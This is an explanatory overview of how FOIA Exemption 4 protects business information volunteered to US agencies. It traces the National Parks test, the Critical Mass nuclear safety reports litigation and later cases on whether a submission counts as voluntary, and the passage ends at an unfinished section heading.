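# FOIA Exemption 4 and safety information that companies volunteer to US agencies

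## How FOIA treats information that companies give to agencies

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Agencies hold many records that came from companies, such as contract bids, settlement papers and applications for drug approval. Exemption 4, one of nine in the Act, allows agencies to withhold some of this business information. It can apply both to filings that the law requires and to information that companies choose to provide, including the safety information that AI developers now give federal agencies under voluntary agreements. How far it protects a company that volunteers information depends on three court decisions, one amendment and some general rules that govern every FOIA request.

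### Who may ask, and for what

Before 1966, a federal agency could withhold records "in the public interest" or for "good cause", and the person it turned away had no right to challenge the refusal in court. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), a legal overview written for Congress, describes the Act as a response to that failure. FOIA made release the rule and allowed judges to enforce it.

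"Any person" may make a FOIA request, including foreign nationals, corporations, newspapers and state governments, but not federal agencies. Requesters generally do not have to explain why they want a record, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that an agency cannot, as a general rule, refuse a request because of who is asking. A company's closest competitor therefore has the same right to a record as a university laboratory.

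The Act applies to executive departments and independent regulators, but not to Congress, the courts, or White House units whose sole function is to advise and assist the President. Within an agency, it covers only "agency records". Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, a document qualifies if the agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request arrived, regardless of who wrote it. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, considers four factors when deciding whether an agency has control: whether the document's creator meant to keep or give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, how far staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files.

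FOIA matters to a company that volunteers safety data because anyone may request the data once an agency has them. While a test report is only in the company's own files, nobody can use the Act to get it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private grant recipient's data were not agency records, even though the agency had a right to get them, because FOIA applied only to records the agency had "in fact obtained". After the company sends a report to an agency, it no longer has the final say over who reads it. A company that is legally required to file must accept that risk, but a volunteer can avoid it by sending nothing.

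Keeping the file on the company's own servers protects it from disclosure fairly well, but perhaps not perfectly. Barczewski notes that in 1996 the D.C. Circuit treated data held by a third party as agency records because the agency had "constructive control" of them, and that a New York trial court later declined to apply that theory to the facts before it.

An agency has twenty business days to decide whether it will comply with a FOIA request, with ten more in unusual circumstances. A requester who disagrees with the decision can appeal within the agency and then sue. In practice, the process is slow. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that makes heavy use of the Act, wrote on the Act's sixtieth anniversary that obtaining records has "rarely been slower, more difficult, or more uncertain". The government's FOIA Advisory Committee, in its *Final Report and Recommendations*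 (2026), also described growing backlogs and addressed nearly two-thirds of its recommendations to Congress. The delay gives a submitter (the company or other person that gave the agency the information) little protection, because a requester may skip the internal appeal and go straight to court if the agency misses the deadline.

### The exemptions and the burden of proof

The nine exemptions cover, in order:

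1. classified national-security information
2. internal personnel rules
3. matters that another federal statute keeps secret
4. trade secrets and confidential business information
5. internal government memoranda that a litigant could not obtain
6. personal privacy
7. law-enforcement records
8. reports on the supervision of banks
9. geological data about wells

An agency must release a record that fits none of these exemptions, even if the agency thinks disclosure is unwise or has promised a company secrecy. A court order forbidding release is a narrow exception.

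Exemptions apply to information, and a document can contain both exempt and non-exempt material. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Even if a company stamps "confidential" on the cover of an eighty-page safety report, the agency still has to go through the pages to decide which parts are exempt.

If the requester sues, the agency carries the burden of proof, and the judge decides the question afresh without deferring to the agency, although courts give the executive some latitude on national security. The requester has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. To address this, the D.C. Circuit introduced the Vaughn index, now standard, in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). It is a list in which the agency describes each withheld record and states the exemption it claims. The D.C. Circuit expects a fairly detailed justification for the particular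 part of the document being withheld. Agencies can also rely on sworn statements from officials, and a judge may read the documents in private, though judges usually do so only in exceptional cases.

The agency defends the withholding, but the company that submitted the document often has the facts the agency needs, such as who has seen the document and how closely the company guards it. Even if the agency wins, the requester learns something from the index, which describes what the agency is withholding.

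### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 covers "trade secrets" and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and ...". The wording is clumsy, but courts agree that it treats trade secrets as a separate category. To be protected, any other information must be commercial or financial, come from a person, and be privileged or confidential.

The trade-secret route is narrower than the everyday phrase suggests. Many courts once used a definition from a legal treatise, under which almost any information that gave a business an advantage could count. The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition in 1983 in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, a dispute over health and safety data from clinical studies. It limited trade secrets to a secret and commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that is used in making a product, results from innovation or substantial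 effort, and relates directly to the productive process. The clinical data did not qualify because their connection with production was "tangential at best", as the court is quoted in *Exemption 4*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act, which is the manual for agencies, cites a similar case from 2001, in which information about an airbag's features and performance was not a trade secret because it concerned the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. Most safety data also record how something behaves, so a company that wants protection for them will usually need the three-part route.

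In Exemption 4, "commercial" has its ordinary meaning, and information can qualify when the submitter has a commercial interest in it. A "person" is almost anyone outside the federal government, including corporations, so information that an agency generates itself does not qualify. "Privileged" refers to established legal privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, and litigants seldom invoke it under Exemption 4. FOIA does not define "confidential", and that word has caused most of the difficulty in applying the exemption.

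Exemption 4 permits but does not require an agency to withhold information. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, is a criminal statute that bars federal officials from disclosing certain confidential business information unless a law authorises the disclosure. If both provisions cover a record, the Trade Secrets Act removes the agency's discretion to release it.

### The park concession audits and the National Parks test

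In FOIA's first years, courts interpreted "confidential" in different ways. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* describes two early decisions. The first, from 1969, depended on whether the government had promised secrecy, expressly or by implication. The second, from 1971, depended on whether the submitter customarily kept such information from the public and the government had agreed to treat it as confidential.

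The National Parks and Conservation Association sued officials of the Department of the Interior for access to government audits of companies that ran concessions in the national parks, and to the annual financial statements those companies filed with the National Park Service. In 1972 the trial court ruled for the department because companies do not generally make such records public. On appeal, in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), Judge Tamm accepted that finding but held that a court must also find that secrecy in the particular case serves the purpose for which Congress wrote the exemption.

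Tamm searched the legislative record for that purpose and found two. One was to encourage cooperation. Senator Humphrey had warned that the Bureau of Labor Statistics would lose its sources if it could not keep their answers private, and a House report had said that "a citizen must be able to confide in his Government". The other was to protect companies that have no choice about filing. Broadcasters, for example, had to give business information to the Federal Communications Commission, and their trade association feared that competitors would exploit it. A Justice Department witness had said that businesses volunteered much of the government's commercial information, but that statutes probably compelled them to provide the greater part.

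From these purposes came the National Parks test. Commercial or financial information was confidential if disclosure was likely to have either of two effects:

- to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future
- to cause substantial harm to the competitive position of the person who supplied it

One was sufficient. Tamm left open whether the exemption might protect other government interests too, and later courts added the effectiveness of agency programmes.

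The park companies had to hand over their accounts as a condition of operating in the parks, so publication would presumably not stop the government from getting them, which ruled out the first kind of harm. On the second, the Association argued that the companies faced no competition that disclosure could affect, since each had a monopoly during its contract and a statutory preference when the contract came up for renewal. Tamm called the argument "very compelling" but sent the case back, because disclosure might still hurt a company in another business it ran outside the parks. If only some passages would do harm, the trial court could cut those and release the rest. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit more than two years later, the court upheld secrecy for five of the companies and reversed as to others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *National Parks & Conservation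 Ass'n v. Kleppe* (1976).

Companies that volunteered information were, in principle, in a better position under this test than the park companies, because they had no duty to send anything and could stop, which is the loss that the first kind of harm describes. But an agency still had to persuade a judge that disclosure was likely to cause that loss, and a company deciding whether to share a document could not know in advance how a judge would rule. This uncertainty was a weakness if the aim was to encourage companies to volunteer information.

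An earlier Senate bill, from 1964, would have covered information that was "customarily privileged or confidential". The next version dropped "customarily", and nobody explained why. Tamm's test accordingly gave little weight to a submitter's usual practice, but courts returned to custom, first for volunteered information in 1992 and then for all submitted information in 2019.

### Why the D.C. Circuit matters most

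Any FOIA requester can sue in the District of Columbia. They can also sue where they live, where they have their main place of business, or where the records are. Barczewski cites a 2011 count in which the federal trial court in Washington disposed of 38% of the country's FOIA cases, compared with 1.3% of all federal trial-court litigation. Judges there must follow the D.C. Circuit's precedents, which other courts have often adopted, as they did with the National Parks test.

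The requester chooses where to sue, which limits how far a submitter can rely on any one circuit's law. The dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2019, for example, started in South Dakota. Few other circuits adopted the D.C. Circuit's special rule for volunteered information. A 2018 petition to the Supreme Court in that dispute listed only the Tenth Circuit as having done so.

The main dates are these:

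- **1966:** Congress enacts FOIA, including Exemption 4, and leaves "confidential" undefined.
- **1974:** The D.C. Circuit adopts the National Parks test, which makes confidentiality depend on the likely harm from disclosure.
- **1992:** In *Critical Mass*, a case about nuclear safety reports, the D.C. Circuit limits that test to compelled submissions and protects volunteered commercial information that the submitter would not customarily release to the public.
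- **2016:** Congress adds the foreseeable-harm requirement, so that an agency needs more than an applicable exemption to withhold a record, unless another law prohibits disclosure.
- **2019:** In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejects the National Parks test and gives "confidential" its ordinary meaning.

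## The 1992 rule for volunteered information: the nuclear safety reports case

The voluntary-submission test came out of a dispute over reports on faults and accidents at nuclear power plants. In January 1984, a consumer group requested the reports, which an industry body had given the government on condition that it keep them confidential. The litigation ended in 1993, after two trial-court rulings and three appellate rulings. Twice, a panel of the D.C. Circuit found too little evidence that disclosure would do harm. The full court then adopted a rule that did not require the agency to have such evidence.

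### INPO and its reports

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the requirements of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses nuclear plants, was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the two bodies worked together in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). GAO reported that INPO issued no regulations and had no legal power over the utilities. INPO relied on peer pressure, evaluating plants against standards stricter than the government's and sharing each plant's lessons with the others.

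All 55 utilities that ran or were building nuclear plants belonged to INPO and paid for it through their membership fees. One of its main programmes analysed mishaps at individual plants and circulated the lessons. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) describes the three kinds of report that came out of it:

- **Significant Event Reports** described a safety-related event at a plant, its possible causes and effects, and INPO's analysis of the problem.
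- **Significant Operating Experience Reports** followed up such events in more detail and made wider recommendations about how to design, build and run plants.
- **Operation and Maintenance Reminders** covered lesser difficulties at particular plants and how the staff had solved them.

A list that the NRC drew up in 1982 includes reports titled "Dropped Fuel Assembly", "Radiation Overexposure of Maintenance Personnel" and "Reactor Coolant Leak Due to Technician's Error".

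INPO took most of its facts from public filings. The NRC required plants to report safety events within thirty days, and it released all of the about 2,500 reports it received each year. INPO added its own analysis, for example by looking for patterns across events or working out what else could have gone wrong in the same sequence. It also interviewed the plant workers who had been there, and they often criticized themselves. The case for secrecy came to depend on these interviews, because a technician who had made a mistake might say less if the public could read the result.

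In a memorandum of agreement signed in April 1982, INPO agreed to send the NRC copies of the reports at its own expense, and the NRC agreed not to release them without INPO's consent. Copies also went to every member utility, to foreign utilities and reactor suppliers that took part in INPO's work, to an industry research centre, to an insurer, to vendors whose products the reports discussed, and to some contractors. A notice on the title page limited each recipient to ten copies and forbade passing the report to anyone else. The requester complained that the reports reached "nearly everyone who may be interested except the public-at-large".

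### The litigation before the full court took the case

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, published an annual study of reactor mishaps. In June 1982, two months after INPO and the NRC signed their agreement, the group asked the NRC for nineteen categories of documents, and the agency found INPO reports among them. In its reply that August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) withheld the reports under Exemption 4. It said that INPO supplied them voluntarily and that release would impair the government's ability to get necessary information from this source, which was the first of the two harms in the National Parks test. The group requested the reports again in January 1984 and sued after the NRC refused again.

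Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC in September 1986. The District Court's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986) describes the requester's argument that the NRC would lose nothing by disclosure, because the utilities already sent it the underlying data and its own staff could do the analysis. If the NRC wanted INPO's version, it could subpoena the reports or order its licensees to file them. Jackson replied that INPO had no duty to report anything to the NRC, or to write reports at all, and could disband whenever it liked. He thought the NRC gained from hearing the industry's collective view of its own problems, and would get a franker and more timely view from a volunteer than from a body under compulsion. He therefore found that disclosure would probably impair the NRC's access to the information. His opinion cites no testimony from plant workers.

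On appeal in 1987, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then on the D.C. Circuit, wrote for a divided panel and agreed that INPO did not customarily release the reports to the public. The group of recipients was large but well defined, and INPO had an explicit policy against further disclosure, which it seemed to enforce. She contrasted the reports with a water company's audit reports, which another court had found not to be confidential because about five thousand members could get them without promising secrecy.

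Custom alone did not satisfy the National Parks test, so the NRC also had to prove harm. It relied on a letter from INPO's chief executive, Zack Pate, who wrote that INPO would give the NRC no more confidential documents if these reports became public. The requester called the threat self-serving and doubted that INPO would carry it out, since the reports helped to persuade the NRC that it need not regulate more tightly. Ginsburg did not have to settle that dispute, because the NRC could get the reports elsewhere even if INPO stopped sending copies. INPO had never suggested that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it had ample power to compel their production.

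The D.C. Circuit therefore required the NRC to prove either that losing the voluntary copies would deprive it of the information, or that getting the reports by other means would create a significant risk of making them less valuable. The NRC had shown neither. It admitted in one filing that the reports gave it no new facts, but one of its officials swore that they sometimes did. Ginsburg sent the case back to Jackson and allowed the NRC to argue that disclosure would harm its efficiency or effectiveness, an interest that *National Parks* had left open.

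Judge James Buckley dissented on the main point. He read the government's "ability to obtain" volunteered information as its ability to keep obtaining it voluntarily. FOIA deals with records an agency already has, he wrote, and does not require the agency to work out how it might have compelled their production. Under Ginsburg's approach, a company that shared a document in confidence could lose its protection whenever a court concluded that the agency could compel anyone to produce similar information. Judges would have to rule on powers that the agency had never used in order to decide a FOIA case. Five years later, Buckley wrote the opinion for the full court.

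INPO joined the case as a defendant after the 1987 ruling, and Jackson found for the NRC again in March 1990. This time he relied on the relationship between the NRC and INPO. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1990), he reasoned that if the NRC had to force INPO to hand over the reports, the two would stop being "collaborators in a quest for optimum industry safety" and become at best "wary allies", which would make the NRC less efficient and effective. He declined to decide whether disclosure would make the reports worse, a question he thought no number of witnesses could settle in advance.

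The D.C. Circuit reversed him again in April 1991, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Harry Edwards pointed out that INPO had strong reasons to stay on good terms with its members' regulator whatever happened to the reports. He also found the friction theory wrong in principle, because it would let any company decide whether its own documents were confidential by threatening to resist the agency's next request. The NRC had by then conceded that it could obtain the reports through its licensing rules, which was much less trouble than issuing subpoenas. Nothing in the record suggested that the utilities would disobey.

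### The evidence on candour

By 1991, the parties' concessions had considerably narrowed the factual dispute. Nobody disputed that INPO would keep preparing the reports with the same diligence and distributing them to its members. The NRC was confident that it could get them from its licensees. The only open question was whether public access would affect plant workers in a way that made the reports less useful. Edwards accepted that the NRC could withhold the reports if secrecy was truly necessary to maintain their quality.

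The evidence on that question was weak. Pate's letter concerned whether INPO would deliver the reports, not how frank they would be. The NRC records administrator who had signed the 1982 refusal declared it reasonable to believe that utilities would volunteer less to INPO if the reports became public, but this was a prediction. Ginsburg had said in 1987 that the claim about less candid analysis was "not implausible" but that the agency had to show more than plausibility. Edwards wrote that the court had searched the record and found no evidence to support the claim.

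Other facts suggested that confidentiality might matter less to the workers. They already talked to INPO knowing that their employers and federal regulators would review their comments, and a large part of the nuclear industry received the reports. It was unclear whether the workers knew or cared that their statements were confidential. The panel sent the case back for evidence from the workers about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to speak. Nobody took that testimony, because the full court set aside the panel's ruling first.

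INPO officials gave GAO a fuller version of the argument, though they were speaking mainly about INPO's periodic evaluations of whole plants. They predicted that individuals and utilities would be less open, and that a utility that had to answer publicly for every shortcoming would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements when it might otherwise have exceeded them. The second prediction has some force, since a report that measures a plant against an ideal will make even a good plant look deficient, but it came from the body that wanted secrecy. When GAO asked the NRC's staff the same question, they referred GAO to INPO's position and Jackson's 1990 ruling.

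None of this proves that the reports would have been as candid if they had been made public. Colleagues in the industry are a different audience from the press, and the case contains no example of what happened after such a report became public. But FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency, so under the National Parks test, a question that neither side could answer counted against the NRC. Buckley's new rule reversed that result for volunteered information by presuming that disclosure would cause harm.

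### The full court's argument

Two of the three judges who decided the 1991 appeal doubted *National Parks* itself. Judge Raymond Randolph, joined by Judge Stephen Williams, agreed that precedent bound the panel but argued that the court should not have added a harm test to the word "confidential". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991), they would have applied the word's common meaning and protected the reports. The government then petitioned for a rehearing before all the active judges (a rehearing en banc). The court agreed, announcing in October 1991 that it would reconsider the definition of "confidential". It ruled for the NRC on 21 August 1992, by seven votes to four.

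Buckley's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) first refused to overrule *National Parks*. Seven other circuits had adopted that case's test and none had rejected it, Congress had taken account of it in later legislation, and it had not proved unworkable. The court kept the test for information that the government requires people to provide, such as the park companies' accounts. Buckley argued that volunteered information needed separate treatment because the government's and the submitter's interests are both different when submission isn't required.

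He began with the government's interest, drawing on the two purposes that Judge Tamm had found in Exemption 4. When the law compels a submission, the agency will receive the document whether or not it keeps it secret. The government's concern is then that the information should remain reliable, because disclosure can still make it less accurate. The court had recognised this in an earlier case about statements that consultants had to file. A volunteer can stop sending documents altogether, so the government's concern with volunteered information is that it should remain available.

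Buckley then made a similar distinction for the submitter. If the government can demand the information, disclosure presumably does little damage to the government. Only the submitter's commercial disadvantage then weighs against FOIA's general policy of release, so it makes sense to require that disadvantage to be substantial. For volunteered information, he presumed that disclosure would harm the government, because people whose confidences it had betrayed would "in all likelihood" refuse to cooperate again. The government's interest therefore already favoured secrecy, and the submitter needed to show only an interest in keeping private what it customarily kept private, "for whatever reason".

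Buckley finally turned this presumption into a fixed rule. The Supreme Court had encouraged lower courts to adopt categorical rules under FOIA where similar facts would generally lead to the same result. Buckley thought it "a matter of common sense" that releasing information given voluntarily and in confidence would both threaten the government's supply of such information and harm the provider. Since the result would nearly always be the same, he saw no reason for courts to decide the question case by case.

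Under the resulting test, commercial or financial information provided voluntarily is confidential if the provider does not customarily make that kind of information public. The agency must prove this custom, which is why Buckley called the test objective. The INPO reports met the test because the trial court had already found that they were commercial, that INPO supplied them voluntarily and that it did not customarily release them to the public. The NRC did not have to show that disclosure would make any worker speak less freely.

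The argument is most persuasive where the agency has no power to demand the information, because a volunteer who withdraws then leaves it with nothing. It fits the INPO reports less well. Pate had threatened in writing to stop sending them, which supports the presumption, but the NRC had conceded that it could get the same documents from its licensees. Disclosure therefore put only the voluntary supply at risk, and Buckley and Ruth Bader Ginsburg had disagreed in 1987 about whether that was the right thing to measure. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, the third member of that panel, sided with her in 1987 but joined Buckley in 1992.

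### Ginsburg's dissent

Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Chief Judge Mikva and Judges Wald and Edwards. She mainly objected to the claim that the new test was objective. She accepted that a company could not protect a document just by stamping it "Confidential", because the agency had to prove a real custom of secrecy. But no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable or served any purpose of Exemption 4. A company could therefore make a whole category of information confidential by keeping it secret long enough to establish a custom.

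She added in a footnote that the majority had not decided whose custom counted. The rule might require an industry practice, as there was among INPO's members, or a single company's habit might be enough. She cited a 1978 House committee report that rejected the idea that an agency could withhold all information it received from a corporation, "no matter how innocuous", if the corporation refused all public requests for information. On its face, the majority's rule refers to the custom of the person who provided the information and has no exception for such a company.

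Ginsburg also argued that Buckley had misread *National Parks*. Tamm's test did not distinguish volunteered from compelled information, and he had then said that disclosure would presumably not impair the government's access to documents that the law required. In her view, the impairment part of the test must therefore have been meant mainly for volunteered information, and the majority had removed the cases for which it was most useful. Her reading of the 1974 opinion seems better. Buckley answered that Tamm's general statements went beyond the facts of a case about compelled accounts and should not control a later case about volunteered information.

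The dissent accepted some categorical rules. The Supreme Court had approved one for criminal records, but those are records about private citizens that happen to be in government files, and they show little about how an agency behaves. The INPO reports described the causes and potential hazards of significant safety events. Together with the NRC's response, they would show whether the agency was doing its job, which is what FOIA is meant to let the public find out. Under the majority's rule, the importance of the information to the public makes no difference.

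Buckley wrote that he knew of no earlier D.C. Circuit case that would have come out differently under the new test, apart from the previous rounds of this one. Ginsburg replied that the court had decided very few cases about volunteered information, and pointed to a trial-court decision, *Teich v. FDA* (1990). In that case, a company had voluntarily given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints about silicone breast implants. The trial court held that Exemption 4 did not cover them, because compulsion would have produced precisely the same results and the FDA had not shown that release would cause competitive injury. The documents reflected badly on the product, and Ginsburg observed that companies do not customarily publish such material. She expected agencies and companies to press for secrecy in similar future cases.

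*Teich* shows how much the new rule changed. Under the National Parks test, an agency that wanted to withhold unfavourable test results had to identify some harm that Exemption 4 was meant to prevent. Under the voluntary-submission test, unfavourable results made secrecy easier to justify, because a company that never publishes such results has a custom of withholding them. The company might never have sent the results to the FDA if it had expected them to become public, but the rule gives the same protection to a company that would have sent them anyway.

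### The charge of collusion

The requester also objected that if volunteered documents were almost automatically secret, an agency that wanted to spare an industry embarrassment could let companies volunteer information it had the power to demand. The group alleged that the NRC had already done this by dropping a planned large expansion of mandatory reporting when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and give the agency access to the results.

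The majority did not decide whether this was true, because it thought the answer did not matter. Nothing in FOIA obliges an agency to use its regulatory powers in the way that will make the most information public, and the court saw no reason to interfere with the NRC's judgement about how best to get what it needed. This reading of the statute is hard to fault, since FOIA governs access to the records an agency has, not how the agency collects them. In practice, though, an agency can greatly reduce what the public may see by requesting information instead of requiring it. Ginsburg quoted an earlier warning by Stephen Breyer, then a judge on another circuit, that business and government officials would be tempted to "follow the path of least resistance" and call information confidential whenever the government needed it.

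GAO had looked into the relationship the year before, at the request of two members of Congress, and its findings give the charge limited support. It found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had reduced one type of special team inspection, from ten plants in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar evaluations.

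GAO also found that the NRC sometimes decided against issuing a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC issued about 90 of these notices a year and decided against about a dozen over two years for this reason, so roughly one warning in sixteen went only to the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff abandoned a draft notice about faulty settings on a type of pressure relief valve after INPO circulated a report on the same problem. The facts of each event were generally still available in the reports that utilities had to file, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought a fault at one plant might affect others. GAO attributed these decisions to a wish to avoid duplicating work rather than to secrecy, and recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject.

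GAO's account of the plant evaluations suggests that a stricter rule would not have solved the problem. NRC inspectors read the evaluations at the plants because INPO did not send them to the agency, and the inspectors were told not to take possession of them or copy them for use within the NRC. Since the agency held no copies, a requester would probably have had no claim to the evaluations even without the exemption. If Ginsburg's view had prevailed, INPO and the NRC could have tried to handle the event reports the same way. The NRC used those reports to compare events across the country, and working without its own copies would have been inconvenient.

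In December 1992, the requester asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Court declined in 1993, according to the later citations listed with the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), so Buckley's rule remained the law of the circuit that hears the most FOIA cases. The U.S. Department of Justice had already warned agencies in *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) that the line between voluntary and required submissions would be "pivotal" if the decision stood. The majority had treated the INPO reports as voluntary even though the NRC could have compelled them, but it had not defined "voluntary."

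## How courts decide whether a submission was voluntary

A company can choose whether to bid for a government contract, but if it bids, it must supply its prices. Buckley did not say in the opinion whether supplying them was voluntary. If it was, much of the information that companies send to agencies would not have had to meet the stricter National Parks test, because nobody is forced to seek a contract, a loan or a licence.

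### The Justice Department's two questions

The Department of Justice, in *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), told agencies to consider whether the submission itself was voluntary, not whether the underlying activity was. Information that every participant must supply is "required", even if participation is optional.

The department found support for this reading in Buckley's opinion, which treated the park companies' accounts as required even though the companies had chosen to run concessions. Buckley also wrote that his rule would not have changed the outcome of any earlier D.C. Circuit case. In one of those cases, from 1989, the court refused to protect financial disclosure forms from consultants who volunteered for review committees at the National Institutes of Health. If volunteering for a committee had made the forms voluntary too, they would have qualified for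 protection under his rule, and his statement would have been wrong.

The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993), a companion guide for agency staff, reduced the matter to whether the agency had legal authority to require the information and, if so, whether it used that authority to get it. The authority can come from a statute, an executive order, a regulation or a "less formal mandate", such as an invitation to bid that lists what each bidder must send. Required submissions therefore include safety data that drug manufacturers must provide by statute and earnings statements that loan applicants must provide by regulation. If an agency could issue a subpoena or adopt a reporting rule but has done neither, the submission is voluntary. The NRC had been in that position with the INPO reports.

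The department's examples of voluntary submissions were six earlier cases that Ruth Bader Ginsburg had listed in her dissent. In one, companies had told the Commerce Department whether they were interested in renting space at the Paris Air Show. In another, a private organisation had shared a salary survey with the Federal Reserve. No law or condition of doing business required anyone to supply the information in any of the six cases.

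The Department of Justice meant its guidance to keep the new rule narrow. It expected most business information to count as required, and it wrote the guidance with the office that sets federal purchasing policy, according to its *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993). Courts did not have to follow the guidance, but many reached the same results.

### The airbag case: a demand the agency could not enforce

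In December 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent an "Information Request" to nine manufacturers and importers of airbags. NHTSA wrote that it "hereby requires" a response and warned of civil penalties. After the companies answered, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, requested the material under FOIA. When the dispute reached the D.C. Circuit, 33 items were still secret.

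NHTSA sent the request without asking for the approval it legally needed. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants information from ten or more persons must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and anyone may ignore an unapproved request without penalty. NHTSA had written to only nine companies, but it expected them to pass the questions on to suppliers and foreign parent companies, which brought the number to ten or more.

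In *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2001), Chief Judge Harry Edwards held that the submissions could not count as mandatory because the test is "actual legal authority, rather than parties' beliefs or intentions". Edwards had joined Ginsburg's dissent in 1992, but he applied the majority's rule and defended it as an objective test that spares judges from guessing what each side thought. He added that NHTSA had in effect "flashed its badge" to get in where it had no right to be, and that this tipped the balance towards the companies.

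The Center argued that the companies had waived any claim that their answers were voluntary by not saying so when they responded. Edwards disagreed, because such a rule would push companies to raise legal objections to every request, which would slow cooperation and waste effort on legal flaws that might never matter. A company can therefore discover a flaw in a demand long after complying with it, and still claim the stronger protection given to voluntary submissions.

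The ruling is clear, but it fits poorly with the reason for protecting volunteered information. Buckley worried that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering it, but companies that believed they faced penalties would probably have answered whether or not they expected secrecy. Edwards called their response cooperative because they had "readily supplied the data without making legal objections", which is weak evidence of how they would have answered a request they knew they could refuse. But at least two of the manufacturers had maintained at the time that their answers were voluntary.

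After deciding that the standard for volunteered information applied, Edwards looked at what each company customarily released, not at the industry's practice, which settled a question Ginsburg had raised in 1992. He found that selling cars with airbags did not disclose the data, because taking airbags apart is dangerous and expensive and would not reveal the specifications of every model over nine years. Toyota had released general information about a generic 1993–94 vehicle, but this did not show that it customarily released figures for each of its models from 1990 to 1998. Edwards wrote that a large enough difference in detail can make one set of information a different type from another.

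But the trial court had made the Center prove that the companies had already published identical information. A requester bears that burden only when it argues that the exact information it wants is already public. Otherwise, the party opposing disclosure must prove that the submitter does not customarily release information of that kind. General Motors, for instance, had published a chart of airbag materials and weaves by model for 1993 to 1996, and its lawyer could not explain at the hearing why this did not count. Edwards sent the case back for reconsideration of such items. The parties then settled, and NHTSA agreed to disclose several categories of information, according to Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (I)*.

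### Contracts, settlements and mergers

The trial court in Washington agreed with the Justice Department that prices submitted in response to a contract solicitation are required rather than voluntary. The department's 2009 guide to the Act counts eight such decisions there, including Judge Lamberth's (1995) *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. National Aeronautics & Space Administration*. Two early rulings in the Eastern District of Virginia reached the opposite conclusion with almost no explanation, and in 1994 a judge in the same district declined to follow one of them. The D.C. Circuit did not settle the question in 1999, finding the prices in that case confidential even if they were required. The answer can change when the parties negotiate terms instead of responding to a solicitation. In 2004, a Washington judge held that terms the Postal Service had reached through "intense arms-length negotiations"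 were voluntary, because it had no power to demand them.

Courts have agreed less about settlements. A company accused of health-care fraud may settle by signing a corporate integrity agreement, which requires it to report regularly to the Department of Health and Human Services. According to the 2009 guide, a federal court in California protected such reports in 2008 because disclosure would make companies less willing to sign the agreements. That reasoning is based on the choice to settle. In Washington in 2013, Judge Beryl Howell described the annual reports of two drug companies, Pfizer and Purdue Pharma, as documents they "were required" to submit. Midpage's *Public Citizen v. United States* (2013), a summary of the case, reports that the court applied the National Parks test and rejected the argument that disclosure would cut off the government's supply of such information. The court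 still allowed the agency to withhold several categories that were likely to help competitors. Howell's approach is closer to the 1993 guidance, since a company that has signed such an agreement must report.

A New York court held in 1996 that the papers needed to get government approval for a bank merger were required submissions, because banks cannot merge without that approval. Wachovia's 2004 application to merge with SouthTrust was harder to classify. Before filing, Wachovia telephoned the Federal Reserve Board to ask whether the application should cover its dealings with subprime lenders, which lend to people with poor credit. The Board replied that the information would help if members of the public raised the subject. Wachovia then added a confidential exhibit naming nine subprime lenders among its clients, although the application form did not ask for it.

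A community group argued that the exhibit was mandatory because the Board could have demanded it. In *Inner City Press/Community on the Move v. Board of Governors* (2006), Judge Restani wrote for the federal appeals court in New York that a submission is mandatory only if the agency "both possess[es] and exercise[s]" its authority to require it, and that the Board's reply was "too amorphous" to be a demand. The group also argued that banks would disclose everything anyway to get their mergers approved. Restani pointed to the group's own brief, which said that publicity about subprime clients had led some banks to drop those clients. A bank that feared such publicity would have a reason to submit only the minimum.

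### Polite requests and implied threats

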